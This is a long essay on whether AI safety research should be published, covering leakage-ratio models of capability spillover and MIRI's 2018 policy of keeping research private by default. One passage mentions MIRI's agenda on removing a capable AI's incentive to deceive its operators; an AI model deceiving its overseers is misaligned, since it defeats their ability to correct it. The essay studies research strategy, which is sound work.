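Dai argued that even if a closed project was certain, the institute would have to stop encouraging open research well before the project started, because open research has momentum. If the project began in ten years and the research community kept publishing for six years after the institute withdrew its support, the institute would have to withdraw within four years. It would have to withdraw earlier if the community were larger or cared less about the institute's opinion. Dai therefore thought the timing depended mainly on the size of the community, how strongly safe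 problems lead researchers to unsafe ones, and the institute's influence over its followers. He at first gave the state of the theory almost no weight, but later treated it as one consideration among many.

Nesov replied that people would know more later, so they should put off the decision for as long as the downsides of waiting were tolerable. That is good advice when waiting leaves every option open, but Dai argued that it doesn't, because each year of open research makes the community larger and harder to stop.

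They also disagreed about what the open work could achieve. Dai thought it was worth the risk only if researchers had a significant chance of building a friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. Nesov considered that chance tiny but wanted to increase it anyway. He thought early research might increase the risk of disaster within a given number of years and still reduce the risk of never reaching a friendly AI.

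As I recall, Nesov put the risk of never solving friendly AI at something like 95% if people researched it before whole brain emulation, and 97% if they did not. By those figures, the research would raise the chance of success from 3% to 5%, making success about two-thirds more likely.

Nesov appears to have meant these figures as totals that already included any harm from the research. If he had overlooked harm that added two percentage points of risk, it would cancel the gain. Dai worried about this kind of omission, because an early unfriendly AI would also ruin the chance of succeeding through brain emulation or enhanced human intelligence.

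How easily that could happen depends on how promising those other routes are. If they offer a 3% chance of success, early research would have to destroy two-thirds of that chance to cancel a gain of two percentage points. If they offer a 20% chance, an invented figure, it would only have to destroy a tenth. Nesov thought that the later routes also had only a tiny chance of success, and he guessed that Dai thought better of them. The two could therefore accept the same estimate of what open research would achieve directly and still disagree about whether to encourage it.

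Nesov's figures also compare doing the research with not doing it, and don't directly cover publication. A closed group that did the same work might get the benefit with less of the risk. The figures support openness only when combined with his other claim, that closed research would not start without an open beginning.

Another participant, Will Newsome, rejected the whole calculation. He argued that nobody can predict long-term effects well enough to justify a more predictable short-term loss. He wanted all research to stop until its supporters had either reached agreement with Dai and others who had reservations or come to a natural stopping point, though he conceded that his comment came from a strong emotional reaction. His distrust of two guesses that differ by two percentage points is reasonable, but the harm Dai feared was also in the future, and in 2012 nobody could estimate it any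 better than the benefit.

### The institute's practice up to 2014

The institute didn't adopt either man's timetable. In early 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that it had to decide about secrecy case by case. He said he would meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one piece of progress. He still thought many questions carried little risk, and Yudkowsky was writing posts about some of them.

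Muehlhauser did not expect the institute's own AI design to be ahead of everyone else's, so he wanted to build relationships with leading AGI researchers and give them useful work on friendliness, while watching for information hazards. Judging each result separately avoids some of the difficulty of judging a whole problem in advance, but it does not address Dai's worry about what readers will pursue next.

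After the institute became MIRI, a donor remarked online that it seemed to consider a lot of its research too dangerous to describe. Someone who was apparently Yudkowsky replied that it was not a lot, and that no existing knowledge was imminently dangerous as far as he knew. He said the purpose of withholding work was to give friendly AI projects a long-term advantage over other AGI projects, which they could never gain if they shared every line of research until it became an immediate danger.

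This argument differs from the supervirus comparison because the DNA of a supervirus would be dangerous at once, whereas this argument justifies withholding results that look harmless. It therefore leaves less room for a list of safe problems. Another reader doubted that the strategy could work, because an organisation can hide a small, specific secret but not a large body of knowledge that people need to keep developing. Someone from MIRI also said that danger was almost never what prevented publication, and that the lack of publications was due to the difficulty of writing things up.

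According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky told a meeting in October 2013 that he needed to describe a number of the problems "as quickly as possible", perhaps on Facebook for the first draft. Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, wondered whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own friendly AI or about producing research that anyone could use.

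Yudkowsky had never had much hope of giving some arbitrary AGI project, decades later, results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders had to work with safety in mind from the start, though they need not be at MIRI. He wanted readers who would do the research themselves. This was a much narrower case for publishing than he had in 2001, when he hoped to spread his theory among AI developers in general. A public description of a problem would still reach developers, whether or not he was writing for them.

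MIRI had a public technical agenda by 2014. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists three challenges. The one with the most questions researchers could already tackle was finding an agent architecture that would reliably pursue a given set of objectives. Another was designing agents that tolerate human error, which includes removing the incentive a very capable AI would otherwise have to deceive its operators.

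MIRI's public programme now centred on the kind of architecture problems that Muehlhauser had thought risky three years earlier. MIRI may have judged that general theory was too remote from working systems to help anyone build one soon. In Nesov's terms, it was still in the open stage. Dai had suggested watching things such as the size of the research community, but neither Dai nor Nesov had said how large the community could grow before MIRI should stop working openly.

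## How much leakage a safety project can afford

Dai and Nesov argued about when open research becomes too risky, but neither estimated how much help to AGI builders would be too much. In 2015 Gooen and Shovelain proposed a way to calculate that limit, which depends on how much work remains on friendly AI and on AGI in general. Their numbers are only illustrations, because they left the real values for others to estimate.

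### A test for one project

Let F be the amount of research people still have to do before they can build a friendly AGI, and G the amount before they can build any AGI. Gooen and Shovelain call F/G the friendliness ratio. If F is 2,000 and G is 200, the ratio is 10. They do not define their units of research precisely, but assume that the two kinds of research are comparable.

A project that produces f units of friendly research and g units of general research passes the test if

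f/g > F/G.

The leakage ratio is the same comparison turned upside down. It is g/f, and in this example it must be below 0.1.

The test works because a project reduces both totals. The remaining totals are F − f and G − g, and their ratio is lower than before only if f/g is greater than F/G. A project with f = 11 and g = 1 leaves 1,989 and 199, a ratio of about 9.995. One with f = 6 and g = 1 leaves 1,994 and 199, which raises the ratio to about 10.02, and later research has to bring it back down.

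Gooen and Shovelain applied the test to three imaginary projects. A rat simulation had a ratio of 6, a mathematics paper 11, and technical advocacy for friendly AI 14. The rat simulation failed, even though it produced six times as much friendly research as general research.

The bar also changes over time. Suppose that in one year the world does 20 units of general research and 10 of friendly research. F is then 1,990 and G is 180, which puts the bar at about 11.06, so the mathematics paper that passed a year earlier now fails.

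Only general research that reaches the eventual builders of an AGI counts as leakage, so the test can also help researchers decide whether to publish finished work. For that decision, f and g should include only what publication adds. If the rat simulation's own team can get four of its six units of friendly research without publishing, publication adds only two units and leaks one, a ratio of 2, which is much worse than the project's overall figure.

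### A venture that has to finish first

A project can pass this test and still leave friendly AI far behind. Gooen and Shovelain therefore use their other model to work out what a group, which they call a venture, would have to do to ensure that friendly AI comes first. Let Fi and Gi be the friendly and general research the venture produces each year, and Fe and Ge what everyone else produces.

At constant rates, the world finishes the friendly research in F/(Fi + Fe) years and the general research in G/(Gi + Ge) years. The venture needs the first number to be smaller. Rearranging gives

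Fi > (F/G)(Gi + Ge) − Fe.

Suppose F/G is 10, and everyone else does 20 units of general research and 10 units of friendly research a year. The venture then has to produce more than 190 units of friendly research a year, plus 10 more for each unit it leaks.

| Venture's friendly research per year | General research it leaks must be less than | As a leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0 | none possible |
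| 200 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 250 | 6 | 0.024 |
| 380 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 1,900 | 171 | 0.09 |

A venture that produces 200 units a year and leaks nothing finishes in about 9.5 years, half a year before AGI arrives. If it leaks one unit a year, it finishes at the same time AGI arrives.

The permitted ratio of leakage to friendly research is far lower than the 0.1 that applies to a single project, because the venture also has to make up for everyone else's general research. The limit rises with the size of the venture but never reaches 0.1. At that ratio, each extra unit of friendly research would leak enough to raise the requirement by another unit, so the venture would never catch up.

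Gooen and Shovelain found the numbers in their own example "a bit depressing". Ignoring everyone else's friendly research, they calculated that a venture must produce 100/(1 − 10 × leakage ratio) units a year. If it leaks nothing, it must produce 100 units, ten times the world's output of AGI research. At a leakage ratio of 0.05, it must produce 200.

### Years and yearly rates can disagree

Gooen and Shovelain judge a project by its effect on the ratio of remaining work. Another measure is the delay, in years, between AGI and friendly AI. They did not compare the two, but their numbers make it easy to do so, and the second measure can change the verdict.

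Suppose the world does 20 units each of friendly AI research and AGI research a year. If friendly AI requires 2,000 units (F) and AGI requires 200 (G), AGI is 10 years away and friendly AI is 100, so friendly AI would arrive 90 years after AGI. To finish within 10 years, friendly AI researchers would have to produce 200 units a year.

A project with f = 6 and g = 1 leaves AGI 9.95 years away, so friendly researchers need 1,994/9.95, or about 200.4 units a year, which makes their task slightly harder. But at the existing rate, friendly AI is now 99.7 years away, and the shortfall has dropped to 89.75 years. Because the two fields move at the same speed here, any project with more friendly research than general research reduces the shortfall. The two measures therefore give opposite results for every project whose ratio of friendly to general research is between 1 and 10.

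The better measure depends on how people might close the gap. If they plan to recruit more friendly AI researchers, the yearly rate matters. If governments plan to halt AGI research while safety catches up, the number of years matters, and in that case the project has saved them three months.

If nobody does either, the project makes no difference, since unfriendly AI comes first by decades. A small project can change the outcome only if the two dates would otherwise be very close. They could be close if friendly AI turns out to be much easier than expected. If F is 200 instead of 2,000, both dates are 10 years away, and with the project friendly AI arrives in 9.7 years and unfriendly AI in 9.95. The dates could also be close if friendly research grows to 200 units a year while F stays at 2,000. In that case, with the project, friendly AI arrives in 9.97 years, slightly after unfriendly AI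 at 9.95. A researcher hoping for an easy problem can therefore accept much more leakage than one hoping for a larger field.

### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, commenting as jessicat, expected that finding a way to reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem would take less work than building an AGI.

Gooen and Shovelain replied that the work of finding such a recipe was F in their model, and that leakage was hardly a problem if that work was easy. If the recipe needed 100 units of research and AGI needed 200, the bar would fall to 0.5, and a project could give away almost two units of general research for each unit of friendly research. But they also said that any extra capabilities the recipe required should count towards F.

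Taylor accepted that the framework could work and restated her view in two stages. While researchers look for the recipe, less work remains on it than on AGI, and their work leaks little. Once they have it, they still need the capabilities to run it. She expected those capabilities to take more work than the ones for an unfriendly AI, and almost all of that work to help build both kinds of AI.

Say that the recipe needs 250 units of capability research and an unfriendly AI needs 200. The bar is then 1.25, but each unit of this research counts equally toward both, so every project has a ratio of 1 and fails. Somebody will be able to build an unfriendly AI 50 units before the friendly one is ready. This is why Taylor wanted the capabilities kept secret. Her timetable resembles Nesov's but is clearer about when to close the research, which is when researchers have the recipe.

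One respondent accepted that people might need to develop the technology for an unfriendly AI before they could build a friendly one, but hoped that good planning would leave them very close to a friendly one by then. Under the original model that still counts as losing, and being close helps only if whoever has the capabilities waits until the friendly AI is ready.

Another participant argued that researchers might find the recipe for turning any AGI into a friendly one before they had an AGI, because mathematicians can sometimes work with a whole class of objects without having constructed a single example. A sceptic answered that the formal models then in use had no adequate way to specify what the AI should value, and that this was the main research problem. If so, the reduction leaves the hard part of F unsolved.

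### Rates, spillovers and units

If both fields in the venture model speed up by the same factor, everything happens sooner but in the same order. Uneven growth can change the order. A venture that produces 250 units a year and leaks 5 would finish in about 7.7 years, just before AGI arrives at 8. If everyone else's general research grew by 5% a year and nothing else changed, AGI would arrive first, in about seven years.

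Taylor pointed out that some advances must come one after another, so each extra researcher in the same year achieves less. Gooen and Shovelain said they had deliberately modelled the significance of research, not the effort behind it. Her point still affects how much leakage is tolerable. If friendly AI requires five successive steps that take two years each, no venture can finish in less than ten years, however large it is. If AGI is also ten years away, any leakage that speeds it up would make it arrive before friendly AI, and more friendly research could not make up for that.

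The model also leaves out the venture's effect on what other people do, though its papers may attract them to the field. A venture that produces 200 units and leaks 3 fails, because it needs to produce more than 220. If its publications encouraged others to raise their friendly research from 10 units a year to 40, the requirement would fall to 190 and the venture would succeed. But if those same papers also drew outsiders into general research, each unit they added would raise the requirement by ten. These responses, which the leakage ratio doesn't include, could account for most of the effect of publishing.

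General progress in AI might produce friendly AI research, if AI systems become able to do it. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, considers whether safety researchers should speed up the AI abilities most useful for this. To hand over conceptual alignment research, people would need AI systems that are both good at it and trustworthy. According to the post, trustworthiness will probably be the harder requirement to meet, because skill is more likely to come with general improvements anyway. If so, leaking capabilities to get AI systems that are better at research would add little safety.

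The units attracted the most scorn. One commenter compared the model to a video game in which players collect research points, arguing that real research depends on certain key insights and that the model fails if friendly AI and AGI share some of them. Another participant correctly answered that the model allows for sharing, because one result can count towards both totals. In the example of the ten and the twenty discoveries, where the bar is 2, a discovery that both projects need has a ratio of 1 and fails, while one that only the safe project needs has no leakage and passes.

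But the commenter had a better point about key insights. If AGI builders lack one crucial idea, they may have finished 199 of the 200 units and still be unable to build anything. A paper that supplies that idea is worth far more to them than one unit, and nobody can assign the paper the right value of g without already knowing which idea is missing.

The same commenter asked how anyone would quantify F and G. A defender compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy from mostly unknown factors, and argued that both are useful because they make people ask about the factors. Someone else wanted probability distributions instead of single numbers, which Gooen and Shovelain had already suggested. Researchers have since tried to measure capabilities externalities with benchmarks, but these tests help estimate g for existing work,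 while the bar depends on F, which nobody has a way to measure.

### The ratio in later debates

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a 2023 LessWrong post, applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge an AI's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The post's author had been in arguments about whether RLHF was an alignment or a capabilities technique, and thought it was both. The author considered its ratio poor because it helps a lot with the alignment a commercial product needs and much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

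The author also worried that people who join an AI company to do alignment research may look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. Researchers who have many ideas and are willing to drop them should do better than those attached to one big idea. A threshold is easy to abuse when the person estimating f and g also wants to do the project.

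A commenter linked the post to Gooen and Shovelain's model, which also accounts for how a project changes the work that remains. Without F and G, there is no threshold to compare a project's ratio with, so the ratio can rank two projects but cannot show that either is worth doing.

*my simple model for alignment vs capability* offers a way to estimate the ratio for a whole research agenda by comparing the number of alignment paths to the number of capability paths. It counts a path each time the agenda leads to something good enough that later research refers to it by name, or that somebody applies to a real system. The method uses evidence that people can check, but it gives a small speed-up the same weight as a breakthrough, and a new line of research has no paths to count.

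*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, also from 2023, made a more fundamental change. It models research as a tree of technologies, each of which makes others easier to reach. Yellow technologies are good kinds of superintelligent AI, and red ones are bad kinds. Some researchers want the yellow ones, some want profit, and the hastiest will build whichever kind of superintelligence they can reach first. A result is good if unlocking it without any research effort would improve the chance of reaching a yellow technology before a red one.

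Under this definition, a result's value depends on which technologies are close and on what everyone else is likely to do next. The same paper can be helpful if the dominant method of building AI leads past a yellow technology, and harmful if a red one is closer. This model is more realistic than two piles of research units, but it gives no formula, so players who cannot see the tree must use rules of thumb.

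The post also distinguishes two ways in which alignment work leaks. RLHF is useful to both companies and alignment researchers because both want AI systems to follow complicated human preferences. Work on robustness (coping with unusual inputs) may be one part of a safety researcher's larger plan, while somebody else uses it to extend an AI's abilities and ignores the rest of the plan. The post describes the first kind of leakage as somewhat less threatening, because a method good enough to make a dangerous AI feasible is presumably also good enough for a safe one. According to the post, it is still dangerous if the method makes larger systems profitable before anybody knows how to make them safe.

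Even a few safety researchers might leak enough to matter, because few other people may be working on the same questions. The post put the number of AI workers at around 300,000, against about 300 in alignment. But it counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a major machine learning conference in 2022, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that year's work on the topic there. Most of the others dealt with present-day applications. The post guessed that an alignment researcher competes with the equivalent of about ten people on the questions that matter for superintelligence. That figure is rough, but leakage of a tenth is much harder to dismiss than leakage of one part in 300,000.

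Eight years after the original model, Shovelain returned to the trade-off with Mckernon in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023), which discusses research that tries to explain how AI systems reach their outputs. They compared topics rather than giving ratios. They judged it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because a developer can use knowledge about the plans to improve the system's planning. They also preferred explanations that help people over explanations that an AI could use to improve itself. Researchers can make such comparisons without estimating F or G, but the comparisons don't show whether even the safer topic is safe enough.

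### Models without a finish line

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a model with no final thresholds. Its "safety range" covers the levels of AI capability that developers can handle safely. Safety research extends that range, while general AI research advances the capability frontier. Developers have to keep the frontier inside the range, which they can do partly by holding back AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the model to argue that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

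In Carlsmith's version, a project's effect on the margin between the safety range and the frontier matters more than its ratio of safety to capability progress. If a project extends the safety range by two steps and the frontier by one, the margin grows by one step. The same project would fail Gooen and Shovelain's test whenever F/G was above 2. Carlsmith's version is more lenient because developers need only enough safety work for the next system, rather than all of it before they build anything powerful, provided that they can tell where the safety range ends.

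*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) includes leakage in a model of competing laboratories. In the model, a regulator helps the laboratories share resources, charges a fee for the harm caused by the resulting speed-up, and spends the money on alignment research. Part of that spending leaks and makes AI capabilities grow faster. The rest speeds up safety research, which gradually removes the conditions under which competition drives a laboratory to deploy an AI even though the expected losses outweigh the gains.

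Kapelko's upper limit on the time safety research takes, starting from nothing, is proportional to 1/√(1 − leaked share), so a 75% leak doubles the limit. This formula applies only below a critical leaked share. Above that share, a larger programme does not help, because the extra money also adds to the race. Gooen and Shovelain's venture had the same problem at a leakage ratio of 0.1. Kapelko's proof is for a simplified model and includes no estimate of how much real alignment funding leaks.

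*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) replaced the thresholds with a risk of catastrophe that changes from month to month. Each month spent at a given capability level adds risk, and so does each advance to a new level. The model multiplies both risks by e^(−S), where S is safety knowledge. Any increase in S therefore lowers the risk, and an increase of about 0.69 halves all later risk.

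This suggests another test for leakage, although Gan did not propose it. In the baseline, ordinary safety work adds about 0.086 to S each month. A project that brings every future capability forward by a month takes away a month of that work, so to break even it must add roughly 0.086 itself, enough to cut later risk by about 8%. The exact figure is slightly lower because the project also saves a month of exposure at the start. The test requires an estimate of how fast safety researchers are learning, but not of how much research remains.

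Gan also asked what a regulator should do before anyone knows whether safety work advances capabilities. The regulator tells one laboratory how to divide its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, with limits on delay and lost services. In the ten cases without leakage, the catastrophe risk under a fixed division was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best choice an informed regulator could make from the same options. When leakage was possible, the gap reached 5.9 points in one main case. Knowing whether leakage was present would have removed that gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

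The gap arises because leakage makes the laboratory advance faster than planned, which lets the regulator move more computing power into safety without breaking the limits. Leakage here is a reason to do more safety research, the opposite of the lesson from 2015. The conclusions differ because Gan's regulator controls how fast capabilities advance, and because the model represents rival laboratories only as a deadline, so they cannot read the results.

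## Keeping unfinished reasoning private by default

Nobody can work out a leakage ratio for a half-formed idea, because its uses are unknown. In November 2018 MIRI stopped trying to judge such ideas as they came up. Nate Soares announced that, contrary to normal scientific practice, most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. He called this research "nondisclosed-by-default".

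### What deconfusion means

Much of the research was what MIRI called deconfusion, which Soares described as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so it seems you could subtract infinity from both sides and find that eight equals zero. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by such questions. Georg Cantor and others later developed concepts that show where the argument goes wrong, and a student can learn those concepts far faster than anyone could invent them.

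Soares thought that researchers were similarly confused about alignment. Nobody expects a chess program such as Deep Blue to take over the world, however powerful its computer, because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some of the danger seems to begin when an AI reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say precisely what that means. Ancient hunters reasoned about the real world even though they knew no physics and imagined forests full of spirits. It is hard to explain why their muddled picture counts as a picture of the world when a chessboard does not.

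MIRI had started a new research programme in 2017, and Soares would not give its technical details. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions. They also looked for a new basis for optimisation, the search for better solutions to a problem. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to reduce a network's errors. The resulting systems tend to be hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a method whose workings people could follow from the start.

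Soares wanted this method to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, though he did not expect it to compete with existing methods on speed. If MIRI had found such a method, it would have been a new way to build capable AI as well as a safer one, so it was reasonable to worry about who else might use it.

### The argument from danger

Most of Soares's reasons for the policy would apply to some extent even if the research were harmless. The main exception was the risk that an insight would, like probability theory and unlike interval arithmetic, have later uses that nobody could foresee. Soares thought this risk called for caution and possibly very long delays, since it can take years to see where an insight leads.

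An insight that leads one reader to a more powerful AI may lead another to a safer one, so uncertainty about how research will be used does not by itself favour secrecy. A better reason for caution is that MIRI cannot undo publication, while it can still release withheld work later. Waiting also lets MIRI choose its audience, and Soares mentioned sharing some findings only with other closed safety groups.

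But waiting helps only if MIRI learns in the meantime what an AI builder could do with a finding. Somebody has to investigate that, and researchers in a hurry to solve alignment have little time for it. Soares also acknowledged that the later MIRI releases a finding, the less time others have to build on it.

One participant in a later online discussion defended having a rule in advance, because by the time an organisation knows it has a dangerous secret, its staff may already have talked about the work. This is a good reason to set a policy early, but it doesn't show how much the policy should cover.

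### Room to think

Even before 2018, MIRI had worried about publishing dangerous results. Its theory of logical induction involved no practical engineering, but in the announcement Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous before releasing it.

Soares thought the prospect of publication also affected what researchers allowed themselves to think. Working out how an idea might advance AI capabilities takes a lot of effort, so they usually hadn't done it, and they tended to flinch away from ideas they hadn't checked in this way. He suspected the ideas they avoided included most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

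Suppose a researcher has ten rough ideas in an afternoon and needs a day to check each one for danger. If nine of them are useless, most of the checking is wasted, and the researcher may learn to stop having rough ideas. If ideas stay private by default, the researcher can describe all ten to colleagues, who help discard the nine useless ones, and somebody checks the tenth only if MIRI wants to publish it. This is probably the best argument for the policy, because it holds even if the fears about danger are unfounded.

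MIRI had tried this in closed rooms and retreats. Everyone there knew that nothing would get out, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

These reports are weak evidence. Soares did not say how many people took part, he described no comparison group, and the participants knew what the rooms were for. They may also have benefited more from the retreat than from the secrecy. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), small research retreats often lead to unusually productive conversations, and much of their energy presumably comes from being new and short. A fairer test would be to send similar groups on equally long retreats, promise privacy to only half of them, and then judge whether any extra ideas were good.

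David Manheim recognised the problem from his own field, biosecurity. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post that linked to the announcement, he wrote that people in the field avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats, because the discussion could give somebody ideas. He said that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real burden. This supports Soares's description, but keeping research private by default only shifts the burden, because MIRI's researchers could speak more freely to each other but then had more to hold back from everyone else.

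### Time, focus and rough notes

Privacy also saves time. Soares wanted researchers to be able to work without having to explain what they were doing or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He noted that people doing early-stage science often worked alone and that many start-up founders have found secrecy useful, though he did not consider focus a major reason on its own. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's post, found the argument convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of isolated work had taught him to trust his own judgement. Such examples leave out people who worked alone and got nowhere, who are less likely to be quoted.

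Soares also thought that MIRI's unfinished ideas would not help outsiders much. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes. Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects but could not express his intuitions mathematically, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed hundreds of pages of his notes into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

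Maxwell found his equations of electromagnetism by reading Faraday. A rough idea can be useless to almost everyone but valuable to the one reader who can finish it. That reader may work outside MIRI, but may also be building an unsafe AI.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested that MIRI post rough scraps for people who might join it in five years and needed something to study. MIRI would post them once it understood a subject well enough to be confident that they were safe, and dedicated readers would work through them despite their roughness. Posting scraps takes much less time than writing papers, so the time exposition takes is a reason to write fewer papers but only a weak reason to keep notes private.

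Time spent on exposition isn't all lost, either. Soares himself wrote that the researchers behind the logical induction paper became less confused while writing it. He also said he had solved the original version of a problem about AI systems that build their own successors, and that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". That paper was still forthcoming when MIRI published its review of 2018.

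### The costs MIRI expected

Soares acknowledged that keeping unfinished reasoning private has drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. People elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their work, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would have more trouble telling whether its research deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and have social downsides.

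Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset some of the damage to hiring, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly overall. MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because it had relied more on outreach and had less funding then.

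MIRI's funding fell in 2018, the year it announced the policy, but the policy probably explains little of the decline. MIRI's review of 2018 reported that it had raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than the year before, and that the number of new donors had fallen by 27%. But MIRI didn't announce the policy until late November, and gifts of cryptocurrency, which had boomed at the end of 2017, fell by $1.2 million, more than the total decline in funding.

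Two years later, in 2020, MIRI received about $6.4 million, so secrecy had not cut off its money. More than two-thirds of this came from Open Philanthropy, up from just over a quarter in 2018. Private research may have made MIRI more dependent on a large funder that already knew it, though Open Philanthropy could have increased its support for other reasons.

Hiring also held up fairly well. MIRI wanted about ten new researchers by the end of 2019 and had eight by then, with a ninth due to start in February. It had spent heavily on recruitment, including eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 alone.

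Outsiders lost a way to check MIRI's progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more theoretical research, had predicted how much it would achieve in each of five areas in 2018. According to MIRI's review, the published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But more of the research stayed private than he expected, so MIRI warned that these ratings did not measure its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

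### Whether secrecy would help the right people

Several commenters on Bensinger's post accepted the policy but regretted its effect on people outside MIRI. Pace called it a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field, but a sensible one for an organisation concerned only with its own research. Someone planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights.

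Duplication can have some value. John Maxwell, another commenter, quoted an account of how NASA has three teams write the same software independently and then has the programs vote, because they are unlikely to share a mistake. He thought independent alignment teams might similarly catch each other's errors. But NASA compares the programs while they run, and closed groups can't learn from each other until at least one of them shares its work.

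A harsher critic, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, argued in another online discussion that the policy would hurt MIRI more than its adversaries. In the critic's view, interesting information leaks eventually, so secrecy only affects how fast it spreads. Among safety researchers, it would spread slowly and by rumour, with everybody worrying about whom they could tell. A large AI developer that learned of it could share it with the whole organisation in an internal newsletter, and would be much better at hiding whatever it did next. The critic thought safety researchers' main advantage was their ability to take up new ideas quickly, and that secrecy would make them lose it.

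Another participant agreed that a major government can probably get any information it wants. But many excellent researchers do not work for governments and have no access to unpublished ideas, so keeping those ideas private can still slow dangerous work considerably.

The critic was not sure how much MIRI was actively guarding secrets and how much it just lacked the time to write things up. This matters because a leak would defeat the argument from danger but do less damage to the argument about room to think, since the researcher who expected privacy has already had the idea by the time it leaks. Frequent leaks would still be a problem, because researchers would stop expecting privacy.

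The policy may also have been looser than its name suggests. One commenter, who seemed to know it from the inside, said that work should be made public without any bureaucracy if all the researchers involved thought it obviously should be. They also warned that the incentives in machine learning favour publication, so people will often consider work obviously safe when the evidence does not justify it.

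On this reading, any researcher with doubts can prevent automatic publication. This veto protects private discussion, because nobody can publish a colleague's half-formed thought just by calling it harmless. The veto is less useful as a safety check, since people who have worked closely on the same idea may all overlook the same harmful use.

### What became of the private research

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said it was useful for an AI research organisation to try this policy, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences (Axios, *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

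In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

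This was a disappointment after the hopes of 2018, but it does not show that the policy slowed the research, which might have gone even more slowly in public. MIRI had no similar programme that published everything, and it had started this one more than a year before it announced the policy. It published some theory in 2020, including a new way of describing agents called Cartesian frames, but it kept most of its other research private by default too and said that the public part was unrepresentative.

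Secrecy could still have contributed to the failure. An outside expert might have spotted a flaw in the theory in 2018 and saved MIRI two years. As long as the research stays private, outsiders cannot check whether secrecy contributed to the failure or whether it prevented any harm. They also cannot learn much from the failure, so another group may repeat it.

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) wrote that many of her colleagues were already working on secret projects. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected training organisation.) By her account, researchers were told not even to ask what others were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an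 executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

If Taylor's account is accurate, MIRI was giving up much of the benefit that Soares later claimed for privacy. The researcher with ten rough ideas gains by telling colleagues all ten. A rule against asking makes leaks less likely, but it prevents those conversations. It is unclear from Taylor's account whether the rule was still in force after 2018.

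She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive, because discussing it seriously would make AI come sooner. She came to fear that she could do enormous damage just by thinking in certain ways, and she connected the atmosphere at MIRI with a severe mental health crisis in late 2017. A psychiatrist who replied blamed a different social circle, but admitted lacking hard evidence for every part of that explanation. Whatever caused the crisis, the fear she described is the opposite of the freedom Soares reported from the closed rooms.

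In the discussion *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, Soares replied to a later post by Taylor, saying that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He responded only to the parts that cited him personally. Taylor said there that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have affected her judgement. Keeping research private by default reduces publications whether the research is going well or badly, so the drop is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

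MIRI has since changed its priorities. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, by its new chief executive, policy and communications would probably rank above research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and considered candid communication a good default. It meant candour about its view of the danger, so this did not reverse the 2018 rule on technical results. But MIRI planned to expand its research team, partly to communicate those results better.

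In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when to expect AGI, and their median answer was nine years. An estimate that short weakens the safety case for withholding abstract theory, because builders would have little time to develop it, but not the case for withholding a method they could use immediately.

### Self-censorship outside MIRI

By 2023 similar worries were common among people who had never worked at MIRI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) argued that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing alignment researchers. It called the result "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI stop publishing alignment research, avoid certain topics or stay out of AI altogether. Unlike a government ban, which would apply to everyone, individual withdrawal mostly affects people who are already worried, while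 the others carry on.

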